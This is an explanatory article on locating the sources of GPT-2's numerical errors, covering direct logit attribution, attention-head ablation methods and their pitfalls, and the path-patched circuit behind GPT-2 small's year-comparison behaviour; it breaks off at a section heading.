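# Locating the sources of numerical errors in GPT-2 by attention-head ablation and MLP circuit analysis

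## How GPT-2 is built and how it handles numbers

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It takes in text and returns a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. OpenAI did not train it specifically on arithmetic, and it handles a few number tasks but fails at most others. To find out why, researchers disable one part of the model at a time, which is called ablation, and see how this affects the answer, or they follow a number through the model until it turns into a prediction. They usually want to find a circuit, which is a subset of the model's parts and connections that accounts for how it performs a task.

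Three questions are easy to confuse in this work: which parts of the model are necessary for a right answer, which parts produce a particular wrong answer, and whether changing those parts corrects it. For example, a part that copies a number from the prompt may be necessary for every right answer without contributing to the wrong ones.

Most of the research uses GPT-2 small, the smallest of the four versions, which has 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Older texts give 117 million, a miscount that OpenAI later corrected. Experiments on a model this small run quickly. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ablated every attention head in turn, with controls, in a little over three minutes on a computer without a graphics processor.

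### From tokens to logits

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) built their experiments in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A sensible continuation is a two-digit number above 32.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. Each word here is one token, but 1732 becomes two, "17" and "32", so the prompt has twelve tokens. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. This sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total at each token position that each later part of the model adds to.

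Twelve layers follow, numbered 0 to 11. Each has twelve attention heads (144 in all) followed by one MLP. Heads are also numbered from 0, so "head 9.1" is head 1 of layer 9. An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) breaks this operation into steps. The head multiplies the residual stream at each position by a matrix to get a value vector. It averages the value vectors of the current and earlier positions, with weights that depend on how well the key vector at each position matches the query vector at the current one. Then it multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream. One pair of matrices determines which positions the head copies from, and another pair determines what it copies. The twelve heads in a layer run in parallel,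 and their outputs add together.

The MLP, the feed-forward part of the layer, has 3,072 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the residual stream at one position, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. An MLP cannot read other positions. In the war prompt, the "32" is the eighth token and the prediction comes from the twelfth, so no MLP at the last position can use the 32 until an attention head has moved it there.

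After layer 11, the model normalises the vector at the last position and multiplies it by an output matrix with one row per token. This gives 50,257 logits, the scores of the candidate next tokens, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 3 to every logit does not change the probabilities. On the war prompt, GPT-2 small puts most of its probability on numbers above 32.

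### What each component adds to the answer

No layer overwrites the residual stream. The final vector at the last position is therefore a plain sum, leaving aside some constant terms:

$$x_{\text{final}} = e + \sum_{l=0}^{11}\sum_{j=0}^{11} h_{l,j} + \sum_{l=0}^{11} m_l$$

Here $e$ is the embedding with its position vector, $h_{l,j}$ is the output of head $j$ in layer $l$, and $m_l$ is the output of that layer's MLP. The sum has 157 terms. Multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and adding the results, so a token's logit is also a sum of 157 numbers. Each number is the dot product of one component's output with that token's row of the output matrix. It is the component's direct effect on the token, and measuring it is called direct logit attribution.

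A made-up model whose residual stream has two numbers instead of 768 illustrates the calculation. Given the prompt "7 + 5 =", the model answers 13. Its output matrix has the row (1, 2) for "12" and (2, 1) for "13". The table's last column gives the error margin, the logit of the wrong answer minus the logit of the right one, which is positive when the model errs.

| Component | Output | Adds to "12" | Adds to "13" | Adds to error margin |
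|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Head A | (1, 3) | 7 | 5 | −2 |
| Head B | (2, 0) | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| MLP | (3, 2) | 7 | 8 | +1 |
| Sum | (7, 6) | 19 | 20 | +1 |

Direct logit attribution measures exactly what each component contributed in a given run, but it doesn't show what the other components would do in a different run. Here, removing only head B's direct effect would make the margin −1 and the answer 12, which suggests that head B is the source of the error. But the MLP comes after head B, and its output depends on what head B added. If removing head B made the MLP add (4, 0) instead of (3, 2), the margin would be +2 and the error would be worse than before.

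Before the output matrix, GPT-2 normalises the final vector by dividing it by a measure of its spread. This divisor depends on all the terms together, so their contributions to a logit add up only if it is held at its value from the actual run. Every component on a given prompt then shares the same divisor, so comparisons within a prompt are fair, but comparisons of size between prompts are less reliable. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, intervened on GPT-2 small and found a few heads that strongly affect which person's name it predicts. They used such dot products to check that these heads copy names, and found that the more weight a head gave to a name in the sentence, the more it tended to add to that name's logit. They acknowledge that the products are not properly scaled, but report that more careful approximations gave similar results. Hanna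 and colleagues checked whether the scaling matters for MLP neurons by replacing a neuron's direct contribution with the one it makes on another prompt and recording how the logits moved. The pattern over years was the same as the dot products had given and only the magnitudes changed, so the flaw seems tolerable for GPT-2 small.

The logit lens rests on the same sum. It multiplies an internal vector by the output matrix to see which tokens score highest. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020) introduced it in *interpreting GPT*, applying it to the whole residual stream after each layer of the largest GPT-2. Early layers gave nonsense or crude guesses, and later ones came closer to the final prediction. After "model with 175", for instance, the top token was "million" partway through the layers and a comma at the end, while the real text had "billion". Hanna and colleagues instead applied the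 lens to the outputs of single heads and MLPs, which amounts to direct logit attribution for every token at once.

The lens may not work, because a layer could store information in a form that the output matrix does not pick up. nostalgebraist suggests that GPT-2 mostly avoids this because each layer only adds to what is already there, which makes it easy to keep the same coordinates throughout. Even so, when a passage called for repeating the word "plasma", the lens showed the word only in the last layers, though the model must have carried it in some form all along. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) found that the lens fails to give plausible predictions on two other model families, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. So if the lens does not show "32" at some layer, the model may still carry it there.

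### How the tokenizer splits numbers

GPT-2's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, which gives frequent strings their own token and splits rarer ones into pieces, regardless of place value. The year 1732 splits into "17" and "32", while 1700 and the years of the twentieth century are each a single token. The token "17" means seventeen hundreds in 1732 but seventeen in other text. Because 1700 is a single token, the model had to learn any connection between it and "17" during training.

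This limits which tasks researchers can study. Normal text never contains the token "17" followed by "00", because the tokenizer always encodes 1700 as a single token. After "to the year 17", a low probability for "00" would therefore reflect the tokenizer and not any comparison with 32. Hanna and colleagues dropped all single-token years for this reason. They also dropped the lowest and highest remaining year of each century as start years, so that every prompt had at least one right and one wrong answer. Number sequences had the same problem, and for prompts like "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17" they had to vary the step to avoid 1700.

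Many swapping experiments are stricter still, because they run the model on two prompts and move a component's output from one run into the other, position by position. The two prompts must therefore have the same number of tokens. For example, 1701 can replace 1732 because both split into two tokens, but 1700 is a single token, so using it would shorten the prompt and shift everything after it. Joining a question to its answer can also change how the text splits, so Huang tested each sum for this and regenerated those that failed.

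GPT-2 produces one token per pass, so a long answer takes several passes. Because each pass takes the earlier output as part of its input, a wrong digit late in the answer may result from an earlier wrong digit. Hanna and colleagues advise choosing tasks that a single pass can complete and that have clearly right and wrong answers. This is reasonable, but it means that the detailed evidence concerns short answers in rigid templates, which are a small part of what people mean by arithmetic.

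### Three kinds of numerical error

GPT-2 can produce a wrong number for different reasons. Sometimes it has no working mechanism for the task. For example, GPT-2 small got none of Huang's 200 small sums right. When Hanna and colleagues gave the model sequences of years with a fixed step larger than one, it often continued them with the last year plus one. No part of the network does either task, so it makes little sense to look for a broken part. One can still ask where the wrong answer comes from, because "last year plus one" is a regular output that something in the network computes.

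In other cases the model has a mechanism but applies it in the wrong context. The parts that favour later years after "lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" also favour them after "ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", where the second year should be earlier. Each part behaves as it does when the model answers correctly, so an explanation of the error has to show why this prompt activates it.

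The remaining possibility is that a mechanism usually works but sometimes fails. In that case, the useful comparison is between correctly and incorrectly answered prompts of the same form, and the difference inside the model may be slight.

Accuracy alone does not distinguish these cases. A model that always applies "later" where it should apply "earlier" can score as badly as one that does not represent order at all. The cases can also overlap. Given "17YY is smaller than 17", where YY is any two-digit number, GPT-2 always repeats YY. Its mechanism for later years would solve this task, but Hanna and colleagues found that the model uses an entirely different set of heads and MLPs instead.

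### Addition errors in newer models

Much larger models still make errors of this sort. In *AI-rithmetic*, a Google study, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked frontier models, most of them from 2025, to add pairs of random numbers of 1 to 100 digits, with 100 sums at each length. As the numbers got longer, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, which usually wrote a short script to do the sum.

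Two patterns account for most of the mistakes. In a misalignment, the answer looks as if one number had been shifted a few places before the addition. In a "close carry" error, the model carries a one from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from a column that adds up to 10, as when it answers 20 for 11 + 19. These patterns account for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's, and the lowest share for any model was 55.6%. An answer counted as a misalignment only if at least its first six digits matched a shifted sum. A random answer would do so about 0.002% of the time, so these matches are very unlikely to be accidents.

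GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, and the model was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. This does not show that multi-digit tokens cause the errors, because the models that appear to tokenize each digit separately made more misalignment errors overall.

The carry errors look like random slips. Bie and colleagues compared them with a simple process in which the model fails at each close carry with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, so it gets a sum with *n* close carries right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were 1%, it would get a sum with fifteen close carries right 86% of the time. The formula fit Gemma 3 27B well but was less accurate for several other models, which erred less often at the last close carry than it predicts.

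All of this evidence is behavioural. Bie and colleagues examined only prompts and answers, so their categories describe the errors but not their causes. A missing carry could mean that no attention head brought the necessary information to the position where the model outputs the digit, or that the information arrived and the MLPs there processed it incorrectly. Both failures would produce the same written answer, so telling them apart requires intervening inside the model.

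## Ablating one attention head and measuring the effect on an answer

The simplest way to intervene inside GPT-2 is to disable one attention head and see whether the answer changes. Michel and colleagues introduced the method in 2019, according to the review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026). They disabled the 144 heads of BERT, an earlier language model, one at a time and found that most made little difference to accuracy. The method takes only a few lines of code, but the result depends heavily on where the researcher intervenes, what value replaces the head's output and how they score the answer.

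### The procedure

Suppose GPT-2 small answers "7 + 5 =" with 13, and a researcher wants to know which heads are involved.

1. Choose a set of prompts of the same form with known answers, including some that the model gets right and some that it gets wrong.
2. Run the unmodified model on all of them. Record its answers, along with the logits of the right answer and of any wrong answer it gives. This is the baseline.
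3. Pick a head, say 9.1, and run the model again. When the computation reaches layer 9, replace that head's output with a value that carries no information about the prompt.
4. Let the rest of the model run as usual on the altered residual stream.
5. Record the same quantities as before and subtract the baseline.
6. Restore the head and repeat with the next one, until all 144 are done.

Ablating a head leaves the weights unchanged, so each ablation lasts for a single run. Because GPT-2 can process many prompts at once, a full sweep takes one baseline run and 144 ablated runs per batch.

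Because the later layers react to the change, ablation measures a head's total effect and not just its direct one. The two can even point in opposite directions, as with head B in the earlier toy model. (Path patching, which sends a change along one chosen route only, can separate them.)

Researchers usually replace the head's output at every token position. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, leave it unchanged at the first position. They start every prompt with the same padding token, so the head's output there never varies, and heads may attend to that token when nothing else in the prompt is relevant.

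Gould, Ho and colleagues ablated each head of GPT-2 small on seven prompts such as "If today is Monday, tomorrow is", one for each day of the week. The model answers all seven correctly, so their results can show which heads are needed for a correct answer, but not which heads cause errors.

### Where to make the replacement

The twelve heads in a layer share one output projection. Each head produces 64 numbers per token position, and the code concatenates the heads' numbers into a row of 768. A 768 × 768 matrix then turns this row into the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. Each head has its own 64 rows of the matrix, but all twelve heads contribute to each of the 768 output numbers. To ablate one head, the researcher therefore has to replace its 64 numbers before the projection.

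An example with two heads that produce one number each shows what goes wrong otherwise. Head A outputs 1 and head B outputs 2. The projection's row for head A is (1, 1) and its row for head B is (1, −1), so the layer adds

$$1 \times (1, 1) + 2 \times (1, -1) = (3, -1)$$

Setting head A's output to zero before the projection gives 2 × (1, −1) = (2, −2), which differs from the original result by head A's contribution, (1, 1). Setting the first number of the original result to zero instead gives (0, −1). This removes 3 from the first number, of which 2 came from head B, and leaves head A's contribution to the second number in place.

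The mistake is easy to make in GPT-2. The vectors before and after the projection both have 768 numbers, so code that zeroes 64 of them runs without an error in either place. Huang found the faulty version in an existing program and compared it with the correct version on a copying task, in which the prompt lists four words and then repeats the first three, and the model has to supply the fourth. The two versions gave almost unrelated effects for the 144 heads (a correlation of 0.057, where 1 would be perfect agreement), and the five heads with the largest effects were entirely different. On DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2 with six layers, the correlation was 0.001, and the top fives again shared no head.

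The faulty version therefore produces a nearly arbitrary list of important heads, and the error can't be detected from the list alone. Huang's code includes tests that catch the error by checking that the intervention zeroes only the chosen head's numbers and that removing the intervention restores the original output exactly.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes the correct place to make the replacement, immediately before the projection. Li and Janson also intervene there, partly because a replacement value chosen freely after the projection could include directions that the head can never produce. The head's projected output can only lie in a 64-dimensional part of the residual stream.

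### What to put in place of the head's output

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output on a prompt $x$ into an average over many prompts and the prompt's deviation from it:

$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

If a head outputs 11 when the answer is a large number and 9 when it is a small one, its average output $\mu$ is 10. Only the deviation from that average, $\delta$, which is +1 or −1, carries information about the prompt.

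Zero ablation replaces the head's output with 0. This removes the information, but also the 10 that later layers received on every prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model. In this example, zero is far outside the range of the head's outputs.

Mean ablation replaces the head's output with 10, which removes only $\delta$. But the head never outputs 10 either, and because later layers are nonlinear, their response to 10 need not lie between their responses to 9 and 11. The mean also depends on the prompts used to compute it. Gould and colleagues computed one mean over 256 sentences like "If today is house, tomorrow is", which keep everything except the day, and another over 256 sentences like "If dog is tree, her is", which keep little more than the grammar. Ablating with the first mean preserves whatever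 a head normally adds when the text is about today and tomorrow, while ablating with the second removes that as well.

Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another prompt, here 9 or 11. Later layers have received both values before, but each carries information about the wrong prompt. The model may give a wrong answer because it is partly computing a different sum. The problem gets worse when the two prompts are worded differently, since the head's output at a given position may then come from an unrelated word. Many researchers therefore use a matched prompt that differs from the original only in the token under study.

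Li and Janson propose a fourth option, optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x \, D\big(M(x), M_a(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the full model's prediction, $M_a(x)$ is its prediction with the head's output fixed at $a$, and $D$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. There is no formula for $a^*$, so it is found by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

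No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage on average than the best constant. Zero and the mean are themselves constants. Resampling a value independently of the prompt amounts to drawing a constant at random, and the average damage over the draws cannot be lower than the damage from the best constant. All four methods remove everything the head's output contained about the prompt, so any damage beyond the minimum must come from what the replacement adds, which Li and Janson call spoofing.

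They illustrate the difference with a model that has two possible answers and relies entirely on one component to distinguish them. Without that component's information, the model should give each answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69. If the component's output is instead replaced with its output on a prompt with the opposite answer, the model puts all its probability on the wrong answer and the loss is infinite.

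Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using the name-prediction task that Wang and colleagues studied. They ablated each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs separately. The last column of the table gives the average effect in KL divergence.

| Method | Replacement | What it removes | What distortion it adds | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The information and the head's usual average | Later layers miss a value they normally receive | 0.0584 |
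| Mean | The head's average output | The information | The average may match no real prompt | 0.0405 |
| Resample | The output on another prompt | The information | Information about the other prompt | 0.0559 |
| Optimal | The least damaging constant | The information | The least possible, though not always none | 0.0035 |

For the median component, the effect measured with optimal ablation was 11.1% of the effect measured with zero ablation, 33.0% of that with mean ablation and 17.7% of that with resample ablation. If Li and Janson's argument holds, almost nine tenths of the effect measured with zero ablation for a typical component was distortion.

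To find a faulty head, the ranking of heads matters more than the size of their effects, and the ranking also depends on the ablation method. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the one from matched prompts, which they consider perhaps the best earlier method when suitable prompts exist. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.590 for zero ablation.

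GPT-2 seems unusually sensitive to the choice between zero and mean ablation. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the effects of the two methods on grammar tasks. The correlation between them was at least 0.988 for Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral, but only 0.541 for GPT-2, probably because average activations are close to zero in the other five models and often far from zero in GPT-2. The experiment ablated individual units, not heads, but the same reasoning should apply to any component with a large average output.

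Finding that zero and mean ablation have similar effects in another model is only weak evidence about GPT-2. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, zero ablation of five selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B reduced arithmetic performance by 60.2%, and mean ablation of the same heads reduced it by 55.4%.

Optimal ablation requires a separate optimisation for each head, and Li and Janson acknowledge that a well-chosen constant may activate mechanisms that the model does not normally use for the task. Another problem is that the method picks the constant that best preserves the model's own prediction, even when that prediction is wrong. A researcher could instead pick the constant that makes the right answers most likely, but that constant might itself correct the model, so an improvement would no longer show that the head had been causing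 the error.

Zero ablation remains common because it takes little compute and needs no reference prompts. *Thinking Sparks!* kept zero ablation because the mean ablations that were practical to run often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. It treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the head under complete removal. On GPT-2, it seems sensible to run at least two ablation methods and to distrust any head that stands out in only one.

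### Scoring a wrong answer

Accuracy can miss an ablation's effect because it changes only when the top token changes. In Huang's experiments, GPT-2 small got 0.0% of 200 sums of numbers from 1 to 20 right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. On the copying task it scored 99.5%, so accuracy could fall, but an ablation could still make the model much less confident without changing any answers.

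Accuracy can mislead even away from these extremes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that when many heads contribute to an answer, a threshold score such as accuracy may credit only the head that happens to push the answer across the threshold, or miss them all.

The log-probability of the right answer has no such threshold. Huang measured an average of −7.44 nats (natural-log units) on the sums and −0.83 on copying, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.06% and 44%. An ablation can raise or lower either average.

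Plain probability is less useful, especially for errors, because the right answer's probability is often already too low to fall much further. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) encountered this problem on the name-prediction task when they changed one name in the prompt and then restored the original output of one head at a time. Two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, are known to work against the right name. But after the change, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by 0.03 at most. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, too little to stand out from the other heads. Both heads did stand out when the effect was measured by the difference between the two names' logits.

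A rise in the right answer's log-probability doesn't show which other token became less likely. The error margin, the wrong answer's logit minus the right answer's, is more specific. The researcher records the wrong answer the model gave at baseline and compares the same two tokens in every run.

In this made-up example, the prompt is again "7 + 5 =" and the model answers 13.

| Run | Logit of "12" | Logit of "13" | Logit of "14" | Error margin | Answer |
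|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.0 | 10.8 | 9.0 | 0.8 | 13 |
| Head A ablated | 10.3 | 10.1 | 9.0 | −0.2 | 12 |
| Head B ablated | 8.0 | 7.8 | 9.0 | −0.2 | 14 |

Ablating head A moves the margin from 0.8 to −0.2, a change of −1.0, and the model now correctly answers "12". Before the ablation, "13" was about 2.2 times as likely as "12" (e^0.8), and afterwards it is about 0.8 times as likely (e^−0.2). Ablating head B produces the same margin but makes both tokens less likely, and the model answers "14".

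The two ablations look identical if the researcher records only the margin. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this a particular risk when the model starts out strongly favouring the wrong answer. Any damage that makes the model less confident overall will bring the wrong token's score closer to the others, so the margin shrinks as if the error were being corrected. They recommend checking the logit or log-probability of each answer separately. Recording which token ranks first is also useful.

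A small change in the margin can be informative even if no answer changes. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) describes a sweep of this kind on Qwen-2.5-72B, a much larger model that sometimes gives a determinant the wrong sign. On 147 such errors, the logit for the wrong sign exceeded the logit for the correct sign by 5.19 on average. The head with the largest direct effect contributed only 0.36 to that margin. Ablating a single head never corrected an answer, and under mean ablation it never changed the margin by more than 0.17. The margins show, as accuracy alone could not, that each head's effect was far too small to explain the errors.

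### What each outcome suggests

An ablation can turn out in four ways, and each has more than one explanation.

| Outcome | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers break | The right answer needs this head | The replacement value disrupts later layers |
| Wrong answers become right | The head may be a source of the error | General damage weakens the leading token, or the ablation shifts all answers in one direction |
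| Wrong answers get worse | The head supports the right answer, but too weakly | The replacement value adds to the error |
| Nothing changes | The head plays no part in the answer | Another component does the same job or makes up for the loss, or the score is at its floor or ceiling |

A head can contribute to an error by doing too little. This is easy to overlook, because ablating such a head makes the wrong answer worse, so the head seems to be working properly. On the weekday prompts, Gould and colleagues found that head 9.1 favours the next day's name but directs only about 21% of its attention to the day in the prompt. Most of the rest goes to the token at the start of the text. When they forced the head to attend only to the day, the probabilities of the right answers rose. The model was already answering correctly, so this didn't fix an error, but a head with the same weakness could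 cause errors on a harder task, and reducing them would require strengthening the head rather than removing it.

A head whose removal corrects wrong answers is only a candidate source of the error until it has also been tested on correctly answered prompts of the same form, where removing a real fault should do little harm. For example, a head might favour slightly larger numbers on every prompt. The model might answer 13 to both "7 + 5 =" and "7 + 6 =" before the ablation, and 12 to both after it. A researcher who tested only wrong answers would count one correction and miss the new error.

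The choice of prompts also biases the result. The researcher picked prompts that the model answers incorrectly, so accuracy starts at zero and ablation cannot lower it. If the error margin is 0.05, a small random change in the logits has a good chance of reversing it, so ablating a head that has nothing to do with arithmetic might correct several answers. The number of corrections means little until the researcher knows how many would result from ablating an unrelated head.

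With 144 heads to test, some will appear to affect the answer by chance. If no head had any real effect and each had a 5% chance of passing some threshold, about seven would pass it. To correct for this, the researcher selects heads on one set of prompts and measures their effect on a separate, held-out set.

The simplest comparison is to ablate heads chosen at random from the whole model. In the Llama experiment above, ablating five random heads left arithmetic almost unchanged, so the large drop from ablating the selected five depended on which heads were removed. But the effect of ablating a head can also depend on its layer. Everything later in the model depends on layer 0, so ablating a head there may have a large effect on any task. *Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of reasoning models, therefore matched its controls by layer, ablating the same number of unselected heads in each layer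 as it had ablated selected ones.

Suppose a head passes all of these tests: ablating it lowers the error margin on held-out errors by more than ablating matched heads does, and doesn't change correct answers. The head may still only be copying a mistake made earlier in the model. If an MLP in layer 5 computes a wrong carry and head 9.1 copies it to the last position, ablating head 9.1 can correct the answer even though the head copied its input correctly.

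### Huang's experiment with matched controls

Huang used a held-out set, a continuous score and both kinds of control in one experiment on GPT-2 small. The experiment used 200 prompts from the copying task, 100 for selecting heads and 100 for testing them. The score was how much the correct word's log-probability dropped when Huang set a head's output to zero before the projection.

The ranking of the 144 heads was almost the same on both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974. The five heads with the largest effects on the selection half were 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0. On the held-out half, ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which reduces its probability by about a third.

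For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads. Their average effect was 0.029 nats, a reduction of about 3%. Another 1,000 sets had the same number of heads from each layer as the selected five but contained none of the selected heads. Their average effect was 0.051 nats. No set of either kind had as large an effect as the selected heads, which gives *p* = 0.001, the smallest value that 1,000 draws allow. Matching by layer was important because four of the five selected heads are in the first two layers.

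The figures are averages of the effects of ablating single heads. The control sets reuse measurements from the original sweep, so drawing 1,000 of them takes almost no extra compute. Because Huang did not ablate any five heads together, the experiment cannot show how the five heads interact.

Huang then used the 200 sums as a comparison task to test whether the heads matter for copying in particular or for the model's predictions in general. For the selected heads, the effect on copying was 0.139 nats larger than the effect on the sums. Subtracting this difference from the effect on copying gives a drop of about 0.27 nats in the log-probability of the right sum when one of these heads is ablated, so roughly two thirds of the effect was not specific to copying. For random sets of heads, the difference averaged 0.011 nats, but it varied so much that 0.139 was not clearly unusual (*p* = 0.078).

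Huang had committed to reporting a larger run, with 500 prompts per task, whatever it showed. In that run, the selected heads still affected copying far more than the controls did, but their specificity fell to 0.056 nats (*p* = 0.274). So there is good evidence that these heads affect copying in GPT-2 small, but little evidence that they are specialised for it.

The result was clearer on DistilGPT2. The model answered 90.0% of the copying prompts correctly and again none of the sums. Its five selected heads had an average effect of 0.586 nats, against 0.080 for random sets and 0.054 for sets matched by layer. Their specificity was 0.492 nats (*p* = 0.001). Only head 0.7 was selected in both models, and because their parameters differ, the shared number does not show that the head plays the same role in each. The method's ability to separate the selected heads from the controls did carry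 over.

Huang used only zero ablation and acknowledges that some of the effect may come from the unfamiliar zero value rather than the loss of the head. Zero and mean ablation often disagree on GPT-2, so a second method could well change the list of heads. Huang also split the prompts only once and did not check whether another split would select the same five heads.

The experiment does not locate a source of arithmetic errors. Huang selected the heads for their effect on copying and used the sums only to test whether the effect was specific to copying. The score on the sums was the log-probability of the right answer, so the results do not show which wrong number GPT-2 gave or whether any head favoured it. Ablating the five heads made the right answers less likely on average, not more likely as a correction would.

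## How GPT-2 picks a later year, and when it does so wrongly

GPT-2 small got none of Huang's sums right, so there was no working addition mechanism to compare with the failures. Years are an easier case. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model reliably picks a later year, but on some other prompts it does so when only an earlier one makes sense. Hanna and colleagues traced both behaviours to the same parts of the model, mostly MLPs in the last four layers.

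### Scoring a later year

The prompts follow the template "The [noun] lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX", where XX is a century from 11 to 17 and YY is a start year from 02 to 98. The 120 nouns name things that can have a duration, such as a war, a dynasty or a pilgrimage.

Most of these prompts have many right answers, so comparing the logits of two tokens would miss most of the behaviour. Hanna and colleagues add up the probability of all the right years and subtract that of all the wrong ones:

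$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y > YY} p_y - \sum_{y \le YY} p_y$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability of the two-digit year $y$. If the prompt gave the year 1732 and the model put 90% on the years 33 to 99, 8% on the years 00 to 32 and 2% on other tokens, it would score 82%. On 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small averaged 81.7%, with a standard deviation of 19.3 points. Its top answer was a valid year every time.

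A model that always output 99 would score 100% without comparing any years. Hanna and colleagues therefore also measure the cutoff sharpness, $p_{YY+1} - p_{YY-1}$, which is positive only if the model gives the year just after the start year a higher probability than the year just before it. GPT-2 small averaged 6.0%, a clear jump given that it spreads its probability over many years. The probability falls again 15 to 20 years after the start year, perhaps because most wars and dynasties in the training text lasted no longer than that.

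### Path patching

Ablation measures a component's direct and indirect effects combined. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, changes a component's contribution along only one path.

The replacement comes from a second prompt, in which Hanna and colleagues changed the last two digits of the start year to 01, so that 1732 became 1701. The two prompts have the same tokens except at the start year, but nearly every two-digit year is a right answer to the 1701 prompt. With the replacement, a component that normally favours years after 32 will favour years after 01, including years such as 15 that are wrong for 1732, and the probability difference will fall.

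The direct effect of MLP 10, for example, takes three steps to measure:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store what every component adds to the residual stream at the last position.
2. In the final sum for the 1732 prompt, replace MLP 10's output with its output from the 1701 run. Leave the input to layer 11 unchanged.
3. Turn the new sum into probabilities and compare the probability difference with the original one.

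The same method can measure a head's effect along a longer route, such as through MLP 10. The researcher replaces the head's contribution only in the input to MLP 10, recomputes that MLP's output, and passes the new output to chosen destinations.

The toy model from the beginning, which answered 13 to "7 + 5 =", shows what path patching adds to ordinary ablation. Removing head B raised the error margin from 1 to 2, even though the head's direct effect favoured the wrong answer. Path patching, with zero as the replacement, measures each of the head's routes to the logits separately. Changing only the direct route lowers the margin by 2, and changing only the route through the MLP raises it by 3. Changing both raises it by 1, the sum of the two effects. In GPT-2, the effects of separate routes may not sum to their combined effect, because several nonlinear layers may lie between a component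 and the logits.

### From the logits back to the start year

Hanna and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, using 490 prompts. They first tested the direct route to the logits from each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest effects.

Some attention head must bring the start year to these MLPs. To find out which, Hanna and colleagues repeated the test for components that act through each MLP, starting with the last.

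| Destination | Routes changed | Main contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | Component → logits | MLPs 8 to 11, head 9.1 |
| MLP 11 | Component → MLP 11 → logits | MLPs 8, 9 and 10 |
| MLP 10 | Component → MLP 10 → logits, directly and through MLP 11 | MLPs 8 and 9 |
| MLP 9 | Component → MLP 9 → logits, directly and through later MLPs | MLP 8, head 9.1 |
| MLP 8 | Component → MLP 8 → logits, directly and through later MLPs | Heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11 |

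The number of routes from an MLP to the logits doubles with each layer further back. MLP 11 has one route, while MLP 8 has eight (one direct and seven through later MLPs). Capturing MLP 8's whole influence requires changing all eight together.

The resulting circuit has four MLPs and seven heads, or 11 of the model's 156 heads and MLPs. It also includes the heads' direct connections to the logits, which matter less than the MLPs' direct connections.

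At the last position, the heads attend to the start year. The logit lens shows that their outputs raise the logit of that year, for example "32" when the start year is 1732. The scoring rule counts "32" as wrong, but the later MLPs depend on this information to raise the logits of the years after it. A researcher who looked only at direct effects might therefore blame these heads when the model wrongly repeats the start year, even though removing them would deprive the MLPs of information they use to produce a correct answer.

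Hanna and colleagues also traced the circuit back to the input tokens. MLPs 0 to 3 and heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 process the start year at its own position before the later heads copy it. Replacing the later heads' value vectors at that position with those from the 1701 prompt disrupted the circuit completely, while replacing the keys and queries reduced its performance by only 15%. This makes sense because the start year is in the same place in every prompt and only its value changes.

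The published lists of heads differ slightly. The paper's text lists heads 7.10 and 8.11, but the captions of the plots showing what two of the heads attend to and write list 7.11 and 8.10. The final digits may have been swapped, since another caption lists 7.10. The conference poster by Hanna and colleagues also includes head 6.1, which the paper's text leaves out of the circuit and its appendix describes as an extra head that a different prompt requires. Anyone who wants to ablate this circuit should first repeat the path patching, or at least test all five heads.

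### Whether the circuit is enough

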